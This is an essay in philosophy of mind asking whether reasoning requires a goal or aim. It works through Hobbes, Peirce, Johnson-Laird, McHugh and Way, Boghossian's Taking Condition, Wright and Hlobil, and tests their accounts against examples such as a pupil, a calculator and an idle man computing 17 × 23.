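# Does Reasoning Require a Goal?

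## What does it mean to say that reasoning has a goal?

Reasoning is the process of starting from premises and reaching a conclusion based on them, or of starting from a problem and reaching a solution. An inference is a single step from one or more premises to one conclusion, and a proof or a medical diagnosis combines many inferences. Solving a problem means getting from a starting point to something that meets a description fixed in advance, such as a route out of a maze or a number that satisfies an equation.

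Philosophers divide reasoning into theoretical reasoning, which ends in a belief, and practical reasoning, which ends in an intention. The psychologist Johnson-Laird gives an example of the first kind in *A taxonomy of thinking* (1988). A newspaper story about a stabbing in a cinema mentions that the suspect was on an express train to Edinburgh at the time. A reader will probably conclude that the suspect is innocent, using facts the newspaper left out, namely that nobody can be in two places at once and that express trains to Edinburgh have no cinemas. The conclusion is only plausible. People whom Johnson-Laird and a colleague challenged about such conclusions often thought of ways the suspect could be guilty, such as using an accomplice or a radio-controlled robot. As an example of practical reasoning, a woman intends to be in Edinburgh by noon, believes that only the seven o'clock train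 will get her there, and so forms the intention to catch it. The beliefs and intentions that a person reasons from are the premise-attitudes, and the one she arrives at is the conclusion-attitude.

The woman plainly wants something. The newspaper reader may want to know who did it, or may just be reading when the thought occurs that the suspect is innocent. Johnson-Laird (1985), in *Logical Thinking*, distinguishes the explicit inferences people make when they answer questions and solve problems from implicit ones, which are rapid and effortless, usually escape awareness, and help people follow what they read and hear. Explicit inferences have an obvious purpose, but it is much less clear that a person making an implicit inference has a goal.

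A psychology glossary from Lancaster University defines reasoning as "goal-directed cognitive activity". Under this definition, reasoning without a goal is a contradiction in terms. Holyoak and Morrison (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on thinking, discuss the wider category of thinking. They do not claim that thinking requires a human or even a sentient being, and they write that it is often, but not always, directed toward a goal, since daydreamers think too. This leaves open whether daydreamers ever reason.

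### Three ways to reach 391

A pupil whose teacher asks for the product of 17 and 23 might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 3 to get 51, and add the two to get 391. A calculator's circuits can reach the same number by doubling 17 repeatedly to get 34, 68, 136 and 272, then adding 17, 34, 68 and 272, because 23 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16.

The third case is a man on a bus with nothing on his mind. He passes house number 400 and thinks of 20 times 20. Then, for no particular reason, he thinks of 3 times 3, and he subtracts 9 from 400 to get 391. He remembers from school that the difference of two squares equals the sum of the two numbers times their difference, so 391 must be 23 times 17. Neither he nor anyone else had asked for the factors of 391, and he goes back to looking out of the window.

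Suppose instead that he had seen "17 × 23" on a poster and 391 had popped into his head because it was the number of the bus he used to take to school. He would have had the right answer, but nothing in his thoughts would have supported it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes between a conclusion merely being caused to appear in the mind and the thinker appreciating, in some way, that it follows from what came before. Hardly anyone would call the poster case reasoning. The case where he used the squares is more debatable, because he seems to have everything the pupil has except the question.

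### Purpose, function and aim

People say of all sorts of things that they have a goal, and they mean at least three different things by it.

People who say that reasoning has a goal may mean a purpose that somebody else has for the system. A teacher who sets a multiplication problem wants to know whether the class can multiply. A shopper with a calculator wants the price of 17 chairs at £23 each. This purpose can change while the process stays the same. If a father presses the same keys to show his daughter how the display lights up, the calculator still does the multiplication, though he has no interest in the product.

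People who say that reasoning has a goal may mean that it has a function. A thing's function is what it is for, because of how it was designed, selected or trained, whether or not it pursues anything. Part of a calculator's function is to display correct products, even while someone is using it as a paperweight. That is still part of its function when a faulty chip makes it display 397, which is why the wrong answer counts as a malfunction. A function therefore sets a standard of success. The idle man's skill at arithmetic also has a function, which comes from years of schooling, though he isn't using the skill for anything on the bus.

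Or they may mean an aim, which is what an episode of thought is directed at. Like a function, an aim sets a standard of success, but it also explains or regulates what the thinker does. Suppose that the pupil writes down 397, notices that the product must end in 1 because 7 times 3 does, and goes back to look for the slip. Her aim of finding the product explains why she goes back, and why she stops at 391 instead of going on to halve it. The faulty calculator shows 397 without comparing it with anything. If the idle man had made a slip, he might or might not have noticed it, and if his phone had rung halfway through, he would have had no reason to return to the sum.

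Finally, a goal is an outcome that a system works to bring about, in thought or in the world. By these definitions, the claim that a calculator has the goal of multiplying is true of its function and its designers' purpose, but probably false of anything that regulates the calculation from within. The last part is only probable because a machine could regulate its own calculations. An engineer could build a device that computes each product by two methods and starts again whenever the results disagree. That device would do something like what the pupil does with her last digit, and it is much harder to say that it has a function but no aim.

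The aim of one episode of reasoning is also easily confused with a person's lasting goals. While a pupil multiplies, her aim is to settle what 17 times 23 is. In general, the aim of such an episode is to settle whether p, where p is some claim. She may also want to pass the exam, please her teacher and become an engineer, and these are goals about the world that last for months or years. Either kind of aim can exist without the other. A pupil who wants only to pass may copy 391 from her neighbour without multiplying, and a pupil with no ambitions may still want to know the answer. So a philosopher who says that reasoning needs an aim may mean only that the thinking must be directed at settling something while it lasts. It would not follow that anyone who reasons must want the world to be one way rather than another.

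### Two questions

"Does reasoning require a goal?" runs together a question about classification and a question about ability.

The classificatory question is whether a process counts as reasoning if no aim regulates it. Those who answer no usually hold that reasoning has a constitutive aim, an aim without which an activity would not be the kind of activity it is. McHugh and Way take this view in *What is Reasoning?* (2018). The practical question is whether a process that no aim regulates can solve a problem. It matters here whether "solve" means reaching the right answer once or reaching right answers dependably, across a whole range of problems and when somebody needs them.

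The calculator shows that the answers to the practical and classificatory questions can differ. It multiplies more dependably than any pupil, so if no aim regulates what it does, the answer to the practical question is clearly yes for this class of problems. The classificatory question remains open. Someone who accepts the glossary's definition will say that the calculator does not reason, but will predict what it displays just as well as someone who rejects the definition. The idle man solved the problem once, through luck in what came to mind, and nobody should rely on him for the next one, yet he seems to have a better claim to have reasoned than the calculator does. The pupil who writes 397 and hands it in did reason, even though she failed.

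Whether a system reasons and whether it solves problems well are separate questions, though arguments in this area tend to conflate them. It takes further argument to show that a system that solves hard problems must be reasoning, and therefore aiming at something, or that a system that does not really reason cannot be very good at solving problems.

### Hobbes, Peirce and Johnson-Laird

The third chapter of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the Consequence or Train of Imaginations*, centres on the idea that a goal distinguishes one kind of thinking from another. Hobbes divides trains of thought into the "unguided" and those that some desire or design regulates. Unguided thoughts wander, as in a dream, but they are still connected. Hobbes recalls a conversation about the English civil war in which somebody suddenly asked what a Roman penny was worth. The war had led that person to think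 of the handing over of the king to his enemies, then of the handing over of Christ, and then of the thirty pence. This train is more like the poster than the difference of squares, because each thought leads to the next without being a reason for it.

In a regulated train of thought, what a person desires leaves a strong impression, which keeps returning to mind and brings the thoughts back when they stray. The mind passes from the desired thing to a means of getting it, then to a means to that means, until it reaches something within the person's power. (Hobbes also allows a regulated train that runs the other way, from a thing to everything one might do with it.) This is an early description of an aim that regulates thought from within, and it fits the pupil's return to her slip quite well. But Hobbes draws the aim from the thinker's desires and fears, so he does not separate the aim of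 an episode from goals about the world.

Two chapters later, in *Of Reason and Science*, Hobbes defines reason without mentioning desire. He says that to reason is to add and subtract, and he treats multiplication as adding equal things together. A calculator can do this arithmetic, but it doesn't reason in Hobbes's sense, because people reckon with names that stand for their thoughts, and a calculator has no thoughts to name. Hobbes does say that the "use and end" of reason is to start from definitions and proceed from one consequence to the next. In his example, the head of a household who adds up his bills without checking how each was made out gains nothing over one who simply trusts his accountants. By that standard, the shopper who reads 391 off the display believes the answer but does not know it. But this "end" is what reasoning is good for, and a person could reckon correctly without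 having it in mind.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce writes in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that the object of reasoning is to find out from what we already know something that we do not know. When he revised the essay in 1909, as part of *Studies in the Meanings of Our Thoughts*, he changed "object" to "aim". He counts an inference as good if the habit of mind behind it generally leads from true premises to true conclusions. This test, though, does not depend on the thinker's goal or on whether the thinker feels inclined to accept the conclusion. A calculator's procedure would pass it, if a circuit can be said to have a habit.

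The aim appears again in Peirce's account of what starts thinking. He describes doubt as an uneasy state and calls the struggle to escape it inquiry, which ends when the doubt ends. Phrasing a sentence as a question is not enough to start inquiry. A pupil who works through a sum on the board without wondering what it comes to is not inquiring, even if her teacher has asked her for the answer.

An earlier manuscript, *Logic, Truth, and the Settlement of Opinion* (1872), takes this further than most people would accept. Peirce argues there that if reasoning must be directed to an end, it becomes impossible once the end is attained, so an omniscient being could not reason. Proofs in elementary geometry of things that nobody doubts would not properly count as reasoning either. Nor would the work of a teacher who already knows that the product is 391 and works it out on the board for the class,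 even though she goes through the same steps as the pupil and could catch herself making the same mistake. Peirce's argument is conditional, so anyone who finds it absurd to say that the teacher is not reasoning can take that absurdity as evidence that reasoning need not be directed to that end.

Johnson-Laird's 1988 classification of thought first separates processes that have a goal from those that don't. Thought without a goal, as in dreams and daydreams, is associative thinking. Thought with a goal is problem solving, which he divides further. It is calculation if each step determines the next. If the steps leave room for choice, it is reasoning when there is an explicit starting point and creation when there is not. Reasoning is induction if the conclusion rules out more possibilities than the premises did, and deduction if it does not. The pupil's multiplication therefore has a goal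 but is not reasoning, because Johnson-Laird does not count every path from a problem to its solution as reasoning. He is cautious about computer programs that try to reach a stated goal. In his view, they act as though they had intentions but lack the knowledge of their own abilities that people use in deciding what to do.

Johnson-Laird's example of thinking without a goal is Molly Bloom's soliloquy at the end of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. Molly remembers that old Mrs Riordan left her and her husband nothing, and judges her the greatest miser ever. Johnson-Laird points out that a ready-made association cannot explain this judgment, since Molly may never have thought of Mrs Riordan in that way before. But a new judgment based on a remembered fact looks very much like an inference, and this one occurs in a train of thought that he chose because it has no goal. He accepts that a person can do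 a calculation during a daydream, so he could reply that Molly reasons briefly and then drifts on. His classification would then require her to have had a goal during that step, and it is hard to say what the goal was.

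## Why do many philosophers hold that reasoning must have an aim?

On McHugh and Way's account, if Molly Bloom reasons at all when she judges Mrs Riordan to be the greatest miser ever, her goal at that moment is to judge her correctly, whether or not she cares about anything beyond that. McHugh and Way reach this account by asking what makes reasoning good. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, reaches a similar one by asking what makes an inference something that a person does.

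Neither argument covers everything that scientists call inference. Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, note that psychologists describe perception as inference and that biologists say single cells infer the structure of their environment. Many philosophers think such talk makes no sense because they hold that only human reasoners can infer. McHugh and Way, like Boghossian, set these cases aside and write about a person's conscious, active reasoning. Such reasoning can be quick and easy. In Boghossian's example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

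This restriction excludes the calculator without appealing to an aim. It seems to include the man on the bus, who is conscious of each step as he goes from 400 and 9 to 391 and then to its factors. His case is therefore a better test than the calculator of whether reasoning needs an aim.

### Rules for hearing trumpets

Beliefs and intentions can change in many ways, even through a blow to the head, and only some of these changes are reasoning. According to McHugh and Way, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood proposes that a person reasons when she forms a new attitude in response to the fact that her existing ones make it rational. This account covers good reasoning but not bad reasoning. Suppose someone believes that if Jane had a beer there are none left, sees that there are none left, and concludes that Jane had one. He has reasoned, but his beliefs don't make the conclusion rational, because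 somebody else may have drunk the last beer.

John Broome's account in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) avoids this problem. Broome holds that a person reasons when she follows a rule that takes her from the contents of her premise-attitudes to the content of a new attitude. One such rule takes her from believing p, and believing that if p then q, to believing q. Another takes her from intending an end, and believing that some means is necessary for it, to intending the means. The woman who wants to be in Edinburgh by noon follows this second rule when she comes to intend to catch the seven o'clock train. The man who blames Jane also follows a rule, but a bad one. The rules have to mention the kind of attitude as well as its content, because a person who wishes that it would rain can't draw the same conclusions as a person who believes that it will.

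McHugh and Way accept that reasoning probably involves following rules, but they deny that following a rule for changing one's attitudes is enough. They offer four rules as counterexamples:

- R1: whenever a proposition occurs to you, believe it.
- R2: whatever you believe, move from it to an intention to murder everyone.
- R3: whenever you have any attitude to the proposition that there is a spider around, drop that attitude. (Somebody with a phobia of spiders might try this.)
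- R4: if you believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the snow will melt, believe that you hear trumpets.

R4 comes from Broome, who accepts that a person who derives the belief about trumpets by following it is reasoning. McHugh and Way reply that this depends on what "derive" means. If to derive a belief is to reason one's way to it, Broome's claim is trivially true. If it only means moving from the first beliefs to the last as the rule prescribes, a person could do that while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. Broome also holds that a person follows a rule only if her steps tend to seem right to her, in a way that she could check by going through them again. But she would only be checking that the step conforms to R4, which it does.

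McHugh and Way think that someone who follows R4 in this way isn't reasoning because she isn't trying to get anything right. She might be doing it for fun. They allow that she would be reasoning, though very badly, if she followed R4 while trying to form a correct belief about what she hears.

R3 shows that the aim must be a particular one, because the person with the phobia has the goal of avoiding panic the whole time and still isn't reasoning. R4 is less conclusive. The person who believes in trumpets on cue lacks the aim of getting things right, but she also sees no connection between the weather and what she hears, and that alone might be why she isn't reasoning. To separate the two explanations, we would need someone who sees the connection but has no aim. The man on the bus is a candidate, since he clearly sees why 391 must be 23 times 17, and none of the four rules produces a case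 like his.

### From good reasoning to a point

McHugh and Way's positive argument starts from the fact that there is such a thing as good reasoning. A good pebble is usually good for something that somebody wants, such as skimming, whereas a good knife is good as a knife, and anyone who knows what a knife is knows roughly what makes one good. McHugh and Way think that good reasoning is like the good knife. People who say that a detective reasoned well don't mean that her reasoning got her promoted. So the nature of reasoning must at least partly determine what counts as reasoning well. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a kind of thing with this property a "goodness-fixing kind".

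A knife has a standard because it is for cutting, and house-building has one because it is for providing shelter. McHugh and Way call these functional kinds. Thomson's examples of goodness-fixing kinds also include tigers, human beings and beefsteak tomatoes, which are not obviously for anything. McHugh and Way doubt that a tomato can be good simply as a tomato, as opposed to good for eating. If it can, they say, the standard presumably comes from what it takes for an organism to flourish, and reasoning isn't an organism. They therefore propose that reasoning, like a knife, has a built-in point that sets its standards. They offer this as a hypothesis, to be judged by how much it explains.

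Two proposals about the point of reasoning face objections. The first is that reasoning is meant to make a person's attitudes rational. But it is not clear why anybody would value that for its own sake, and a person can make her attitudes more consistent in many ways that are not good reasoning, such as forgetting one of two conflicting beliefs. The second is that reasoning is meant to produce attitudes that reasons support. But people easily come by those without reasoning, and a person can reason well from false premises, which are not reasons for anything.

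Good theoretical reasoning preserves truth. Reasoning from true beliefs leads to true beliefs, always in deduction and normally in looser reasoning, such as believing what somebody tells you. A true belief gets its object right, and McHugh and Way call any attitude that does this fitting. It is fitting to fear a tiger that is running at you, but not a kitten. An intention is fitting if what the person intends is worth choosing. If it is fitting for the woman to intend to be in Edinburgh by noon, and true that only the seven o'clock train will get her there, then it is fitting for her to intend to catch it. Good practical reasoning thus preserves fittingness too, and McHugh and Way conclude that the point of all reasoning is to get fitting attitudes.

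This conclusion makes it easier than Peirce's 1872 argument does to count the teacher as reasoning when she works out on the board a product she already knows. McHugh and Way allow that reasoning can end with a person keeping an attitude she already had, so the teacher can be reasoning even though she learns nothing.

### Building a house and playing chess

A calculator also has a point, but it doesn't pursue an aim. So McHugh and Way need a further argument to show that reasoners must have one, and they give it by comparing reasoning with two other activities.

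McHugh and Way argue that reasoning has an aim in the strong sense that nothing counts as reasoning unless that aim regulates it. Not every activity with a point is like this. The point of chess is to checkmate the opponent, and this makes moves good or bad, but a father who lets his daughter win is still playing chess. By playing, he subjects himself to a standard set by the game's conventions, even though he isn't trying to meet it. Building a house, however, must be regulated by the aim of providing shelter. Someone who piles up bricks to get them out of the way, and happens to end up with four walls, hasn't been building a house. McHugh and Way infer that reasoning is like building a house, because no convention settles what good reasoning is.

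This inference works only if an activity must get its point either from convention or from the aim of the person doing it. Chewing seems to be a counterexample. Its point is to break up food for digestion, and it got that point from natural selection, as the heart did. A man reading a newspaper over dinner can therefore chew well or badly, even though no convention sets the standard and he need not be thinking about digestion or trying to aid it.

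McHugh and Way argue against the suggestion that evolution sets the standards of reasoning. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that the main function of human reasoning is social and involves exchanging arguments. McHugh and Way answer that thinkers with a quite different evolutionary history could still reason, and that a biased argument is still bad reasoning even if it serves the social function. These are good reasons to doubt that evolution sets the standard, but they don't show that the thinker's own aim does. The standard could instead come from the nature of belief, for example, if a false belief is a mistake however a person came by it.

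McHugh and Way also support the comparison with house-building by observing that nobody who reasons can be indifferent to the standards of good reasoning. They give examples of people correcting themselves. Someone who usually believes what she hears won't believe Joe if she thinks he is a liar. Someone who has promised to meet Jenny for lunch will drop the plan if keeping it would mean leaving a person to die. And someone who finds that her beliefs lead to an absurd conclusion will often give up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion. These corrections are good evidence that people adjust their thinking to a standard. The fact that people can't reason any way they like is weaker evidence, since they can't see things any way they like either, and what a person sees does not have to depend on what she is trying to do.

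They also observe that some reasoning clearly aims to get things right. A person who asks herself whether p, or whether to do something, wants a true belief or a correct decision, and this guides her thinking. Nobody would dispute that, but it shows only that reasoning can have an aim, just as people can walk without a destination even though most are on their way somewhere.

Finally, McHugh and Way say that even when nobody has formulated a question, reasoning has a direction, which distinguishes it from drifting in thought and explains why it takes a particular path and stops where it does. They think an aim gives it this direction. This doesn't fit the man on the bus very well. He drifts from 400 to 9 to 391, and he thinks of 23 times 17 because he has just subtracted one square from another and remembers from school how to factor the result. His knowledge and his previous thought explain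 the path, and he stops because nothing else occurs to him.

McHugh and Way could say that he was only drifting and so didn't reason. That would be hard to accept, since he reached a conclusion, had good grounds for it and understood why they were good. It would also come close to ruling out aimless reasoning by definition, because they limit their subject at the outset to active reasoning and later say that having an aim is what makes reasoning active.

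They could say instead that he did have the aim. On their view, a person can aim at getting things right without thinking about it, as long as her way of thinking is sensitive to what would get things right. They say a reasoner follows a General Rule, which is to get fitting attitudes and not unfitting ones whenever she revises her attitudes. The rule doesn't require her to revise any, or to have as many fitting ones as possible. If the man had noticed that 3 times 7 ends in 1 and that his number didn't, he would presumably have taken back his conclusion, so he may well have been following this rule. This answer is the more plausible one, but an aim this slight doesn't explain why he began the calculation, and it wouldn't make him return to it after a phone call.

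### Inference as something we do

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from the difference between inferring one belief from another and merely having one belief cause another. In an example he borrows from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees Aline, is so startled that he drops his coffee, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helps cause his belief about the shirt, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Even direct causation isn't enough for inference. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having a lot of fun, immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first.

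Boghossian thinks the logician Gottlob Frege identified what is missing. The depressive doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of other people's suffering. According to Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

Boghossian bases the Taking Condition on the idea that reasoning is "something we do, not just something that happens to us". The person herself reasons, rather than some mechanism inside her, and she does it with the aim of figuring out what her other beliefs imply or support. Boghossian finds it hard to see how anyone could do this without taking some things to support others. He therefore argues from the aim of reasoning to the Taking Condition.

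Boghossian adds that the condition explains two other facts. First, a mathematician should worry if somebody shows that her premises don't entail her conclusion, but a scientist who meant his premises only to make his conclusion probable need not. The difference seems to lie in what each of them took the premises to do. Second, it seems impossible, and not just unreasonable, for an ordinary person to infer Fermat's Last Theorem in one step from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although the theorem does follow from them. Boghossian thinks this is because an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem without going through a proof.

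McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, agree with Boghossian that inference is active because it has an aim, but they think he has chosen the wrong aim. Someone who has lost her keys, and who reasons that they are in her bag because they are not in her jacket, wants to know where her keys are, not what her beliefs about the jacket support. They also mention that some philosophers, including Kieran Setiya and Galen Strawson, deny that inference is active.

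But even if inference is something we do, it may not need an aim. A woman who hums while she washes up is doing something, but she need not be trying to achieve anything by humming. One could insist that she is at least aiming to hum. The man on the bus could be aiming to infer in the same sense, but it would not follow that he was aiming at the truth.

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, offers a way to treat inference as an activity without mentioning an aim. He argues that a bodily movement is an action because the person does it for reasons. For example, a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Wright's Simple Proposal is that a person infers a conclusion when she accepts it for the reason that she accepts the premises. On this view, inference is a special case of acting for reasons.

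The two cases differ, though, because the woman's reasons include a desire. Wright says that accepting a conclusion isn't an inference if a desire is among the reasons for accepting it. His example is Pascal's Wager, in which a person comes to believe in God because of what she stands to gain. This seems to rule out even a desire for the truth as one of a person's reasons for an inference. The man on the bus accepts that 391 is 23 times 17 for the reason that it is 400 minus 9, so on Wright's proposal he infers it, and we don't need to attribute an aim to him. McHugh and Way could reply that an aim can regulate an inference without being one of the reasons for it. Wright admits that he has no further analysis of what it is to act for one reason and not another, so his proposal doesn't refute them, though it does show that an account of reasoning can treat the person as active without appealing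 to an aim.

### Should the Taking Condition go?

Boghossian admits that it is hard to say what "taking" is. One difficulty with treating it as a belief that the premises support the conclusion is that someone may reason without knowing what a premise is or what it means for one thing to support another. He gives the example of Luke, a boy playing hide-and-seek, who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. Luke reasons that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge.

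Such a belief would also need justification. McHugh and Way give the example of a detective who infers from fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. If she must first believe that the prints support this conclusion, what makes that belief rational is probably that she inferred it from something more general about fingerprints. That inference would also need a belief about support.

Wright argues that the same problem arises however one understands taking, as long as it is a state that somehow approves the step. If the approval covers all steps of a certain form, the thinker must infer that this step has that form. If it covers only this step, she must have derived it from something more general, because people can make endlessly many inferences that they have never made before, and deriving it that way looks like an inference too. Either way, she would have to make infinitely many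 inferences before she could make one. Making the process unconscious doesn't help, because unconscious mechanisms can't complete an infinite series either.

The regress stops if some state can control a step of thought without the thinker having to work out what that state requires. But then she makes some reasonable steps without taking them to be reasonable. Wright finds no good reason why ordinary inferences couldn't be steps of this kind, so he concludes that we should reject the Taking Condition.

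Boghossian knew about the regress but drew a different conclusion from it. He thinks that inferring is following a rule, that following a rule already involves treating one thing as a reason for another, and that nobody can analyse rule-following in simpler terms. McHugh and Way object that a special, unanalysed kind of taking explains nothing unless someone says more about it. In a 2018 paper, Boghossian himself remarks that the inference about wet streets seems to involve no taking state, although an adult would be capable of having one. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition* (2023), Smithies argues that the condition, even if coherent, can't plausibly account for all the knowledge that people ordinarily think they get by inference, and that philosophers can understand inference without it.

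The arguments for the condition are also weaker than they look. Boghossian admits that taking must itself cause the conclusion in the right way, so taking doesn't solve the problem that Plantinga's example raises. McHugh and Way add that whatever does solve it will probably explain the case of the depressive too. Boghossian says people can't infer Fermat's theorem from the axioms because they can't take the axioms to support it, but McHugh and Way point out that this second inability needs explaining just as much. Also, not every reasoner has a view on whether her premises guarantee her conclusion or only make it likely.

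If the Taking Condition is false, reasoning may still have an aim, depending on how closely the two are connected. If Boghossian is right that a person can't reason with an aim without taking her premises to support her conclusion, every objection to the Taking Condition is also an objection to the claim that reasoning has an aim. McHugh and Way avoid this by denying that reasoning with an aim requires taking. Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment’s aimless heart*, instead holds that a person who rationally does something with an aim must regard it as a means to that aim, and concludes that people don't aim at the truth when they infer.

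### Reasoning that one believes to be bad

It would be very odd to think, "My horoscope promised great things, so I will pass the test, but my horoscope is no evidence that I will pass the test." In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* (2014), Ulf Hlobil argues that whether a theory of inference can explain this oddness is a better test of it than whether it meets the Taking Condition. The Taking Condition offers a simple explanation, which is that the person must take the horoscope to be evidence in order to infer anything from it, and then denies that it is. McHugh and Way instead appeal to the aim of reasoning, explaining that the person is trying to form a true belief by means they know to be unreliable.

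In *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, Hlobil (2018) replies that this explanation fails. He distinguishes what is merely irrational from what is absurd. A gambler who thinks that red is due after a long run of black is irrational, but he may feel no tension between his thoughts. But nobody can consciously think the thought about the horoscope without noticing that it clashes with itself. A theory of inference has to explain this clash.

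McHugh and Way say that a reasoner has an aim because she tends to form beliefs in certain ways, and these ways tend to change so that they lead to true beliefs more often. Hlobil points out that visual perception is like this too. People who wear inverting glasses see everything upside down at first, but after several days their vision adjusts and they see things the right way up. Visual impressions also have a standard of success, which is to show things as they are. But in the Müller-Lyer illusion, a person can see two lines as unequal in length while knowing that they are equal, and there is nothing absurd about this. So even if a process has a standard and adjusts itself to meet it, a person can think that the process has gone wrong without absurdity.

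Reasoning is conscious, and a person does it in a sense in which she doesn't do her seeing. Hlobil argues that none of these differences fills the gap in McHugh and Way's explanation. A person can be conscious of how an illusion works and still have it without absurdity. People who decide that a way of reasoning is bad can't keep using it without a clash, but this is the fact that McHugh and Way set out to explain. They might reply that it is absurd to follow a rule that one believes to be bad. Hlobil agrees, but thinks this is just as puzzling. The explanation would succeed if a person who reasons with an aim had to represent what she is doing as a good way of achieving it, but that is more or less the Taking Condition, which McHugh and Way wanted to do without.

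McHugh and Way's 2016 paper contains a possible way out, the suggestion that going against one's own judgment about the evidence may simply be a basic form of irrationality. They compare it with believing something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. This is just as strange, and nobody could explain it by saying that every belief comes with a further belief that there is a reason for it, since that further belief would need another, and so on forever. If they take this way out, though, the aim no longer explains the oddness. That weakens the case for the aim, because McHugh and Way asked readers to accept it as a hypothesis on the basis of how much it explains.

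### Having a standard and pursuing it

The standard of preserving fittingness also has a problem. The rule "whatever you believe, move from it to believing that 17 times 23 is 391" never leads from a true belief to a false one, because the product is always 391. The rule therefore preserves fittingness, but it is a terrible way to reason. McHugh and Way concede in a footnote that some rules that preserve fittingness are not good ones, and say that good rules must meet further conditions, which they discuss elsewhere. The discussion note *Fittingness and Good Reasoning* argues that their view is incorrect because some steps in thought preserve fittingness but aren't good reasoning.

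Further conditions may well repair the account of good reasoning. But McHugh and Way posited a point of reasoning in order to explain the standards of good reasoning. If some of those standards come from another source, such as a requirement that the thinker can see why the conclusion follows, then the point explains less than it seemed to. That would count against McHugh and Way's claim that the point of reasoning fixes those standards.

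Even if they are right and getting things right is the standard for all reasoning, it doesn't follow that everyone who reasons is trying to get things right. The father who lets his daughter win is playing badly by the standard of chess, but he isn't trying to play well. The faulty calculator that displays 397 fails to meet a standard it isn't trying to meet. By Peirce's test, an inference is good if the habit behind it generally leads from truth to truth, whatever the thinker wants.

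The standard for reasoning might come from belief, as suggested above, in which case good reasoning would be reasoning that tends to produce correct beliefs. McHugh and Way think that the standard for belief comes from its role in reasoning instead. Someone who believes that Jane had a beer is disposed to reason from this to further beliefs, and those will tend to be true only if Jane did have one. In their view, this is why a belief is fitting only if it is true. Fantasising that Jane had a beer plays no such role in reasoning, and a fantasy can't be correct or incorrect. This idea is attractive, and it would give reasoning a point that doesn't depend on a standard for belief. But that point could still be a function, since nothing in the explanation requires the person to pursue it.

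The better evidence that a reasoner does pursue this aim is how people react to their own mistakes. The father can agree that he is about to lose his queen and carry on, but a woman who agrees that her argument is fallacious can't carry on in the same way. She may keep the conclusion, but McHugh and Way find it hard to make sense of her still reasoning to it by an argument she recognises as fallacious. This difference shows up in what she does, not just in how other people assess her.

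But this shows only that a reasoner responds to a mistake once she has noticed it. The engineer's device that works out each product by two methods, and starts again when the results differ, does something similar. McHugh and Way would not count it as a reasoner, but that is because they are writing about the conscious thinking of persons, not because of how well it corrects itself. The man on the bus is conscious, and he would probably have corrected himself if he had noticed a slip. So whether he had an aim depends on whether being ready to correct oneself is enough to have one.

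## What makes a step of thought aimed at truth?

Ann is at a party. She believes that Jane had a beer, and that if Jane had one, there are none left. She concludes that there are none left. In McHugh and Way's account of this example, Ann is aiming at a true belief. But she can draw this conclusion without telling herself that she wants a true belief, so something else about her or the inference must give the inference that aim.

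Horst (2021), in *How Reasoning Aims at Truth*, compares several views of what makes a step of thought aim at truth. He assumes that theoretical reasoning aims at truth, though most of his argument would also work if the aim were knowledge. Any such view must allow that a step can aim at truth and miss. Ann may reason well from the false premise that Jane's bottle held beer, when it held ginger ale. Someone else may reason badly, inferring that Jane had a beer from the fact that none are left. Both aim at truth, but end up with a belief that is false or might easily have been.

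### Intending to believe what is true

The most familiar way to aim at something is to intend it. A man crossing the road to go to the shop is aiming to get there because his intention to get there guides his crossing. Perhaps Ann's inference aims at truth because an intention to believe what is true guides it.

The difficulty is how this intention could guide Ann, since it doesn't mention beer. To carry it out, she would have to work out whether, given what she believes, it is true that there is no beer left. But that is the reasoning the intention was supposed to explain. Horst concludes that the account threatens to be circular, or else to start a regress in which each piece of reasoning needs another to carry out its intention.

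Boghossian finds the same regress in following a rule. Someone whose rule is to answer any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives follows that rule only if she answers because of it, and not just because she happens to be at her desk. If following a rule means acting on an intention, she has to keep in mind what the rule requires, notice that an email has arrived, and infer that she must answer it now. Habit may make this inference so quick that she doesn't notice it, but Boghossian points out that she still makes it.

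Now suppose that every inference also consists in following a rule. Ann's rule is modus ponens, which leads from p, and if p then q, to q. To follow it, she must infer that it applies to her beliefs about Jane. That inference has its own rule, which she must infer how to apply, and so on. As Wright observes, each of these inferences has a different conclusion, so Ann can't substitute one for the rest. She would have to complete infinitely many before she could conclude anything about the beer.

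The regress depends on the false assumption that acting on an intention always takes an inference. A woman who intends to raise her arm usually just raises it. McHugh and Way accept this, but they distinguish reasoning from raising an arm. On their view, Ann infers as a means to getting a true belief, and her intention to get one doesn't specify which inference to make.

*What Is It to Follow a Rule?* defends the intentional account by positing a built-in mental mechanism that responds to the structure of what a person has in mind, so that she can apply a rule without first inferring what it requires. This might well stop the regress. But if a mechanism can take Ann from an intention to the right step without an inference, it is hard to see why a similar one couldn't take her straight from her two beliefs to the third, without any intention. The intentional account also seems to require too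 much of children. Luke, the boy playing hide-and-seek, can work out that his friend is behind the hedge long before he has any intentions about his own beliefs.

### Being disposed to get things right

McHugh and Way therefore look for an aim in how a person tends to reason. They think that when Ann follows modus ponens, she is also following their General Rule, which for beliefs means getting true ones and not false ones. She can do so without thinking about whether her way of reasoning preserves truth.

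In their view, following a rule means trying to satisfy it. If two people leave an urgent email unanswered, only the one who follows the email rule has failed at something she was trying to do. Likewise, if Ann follows the General Rule and ends up with a false belief about the beer, she has failed by her own standard.

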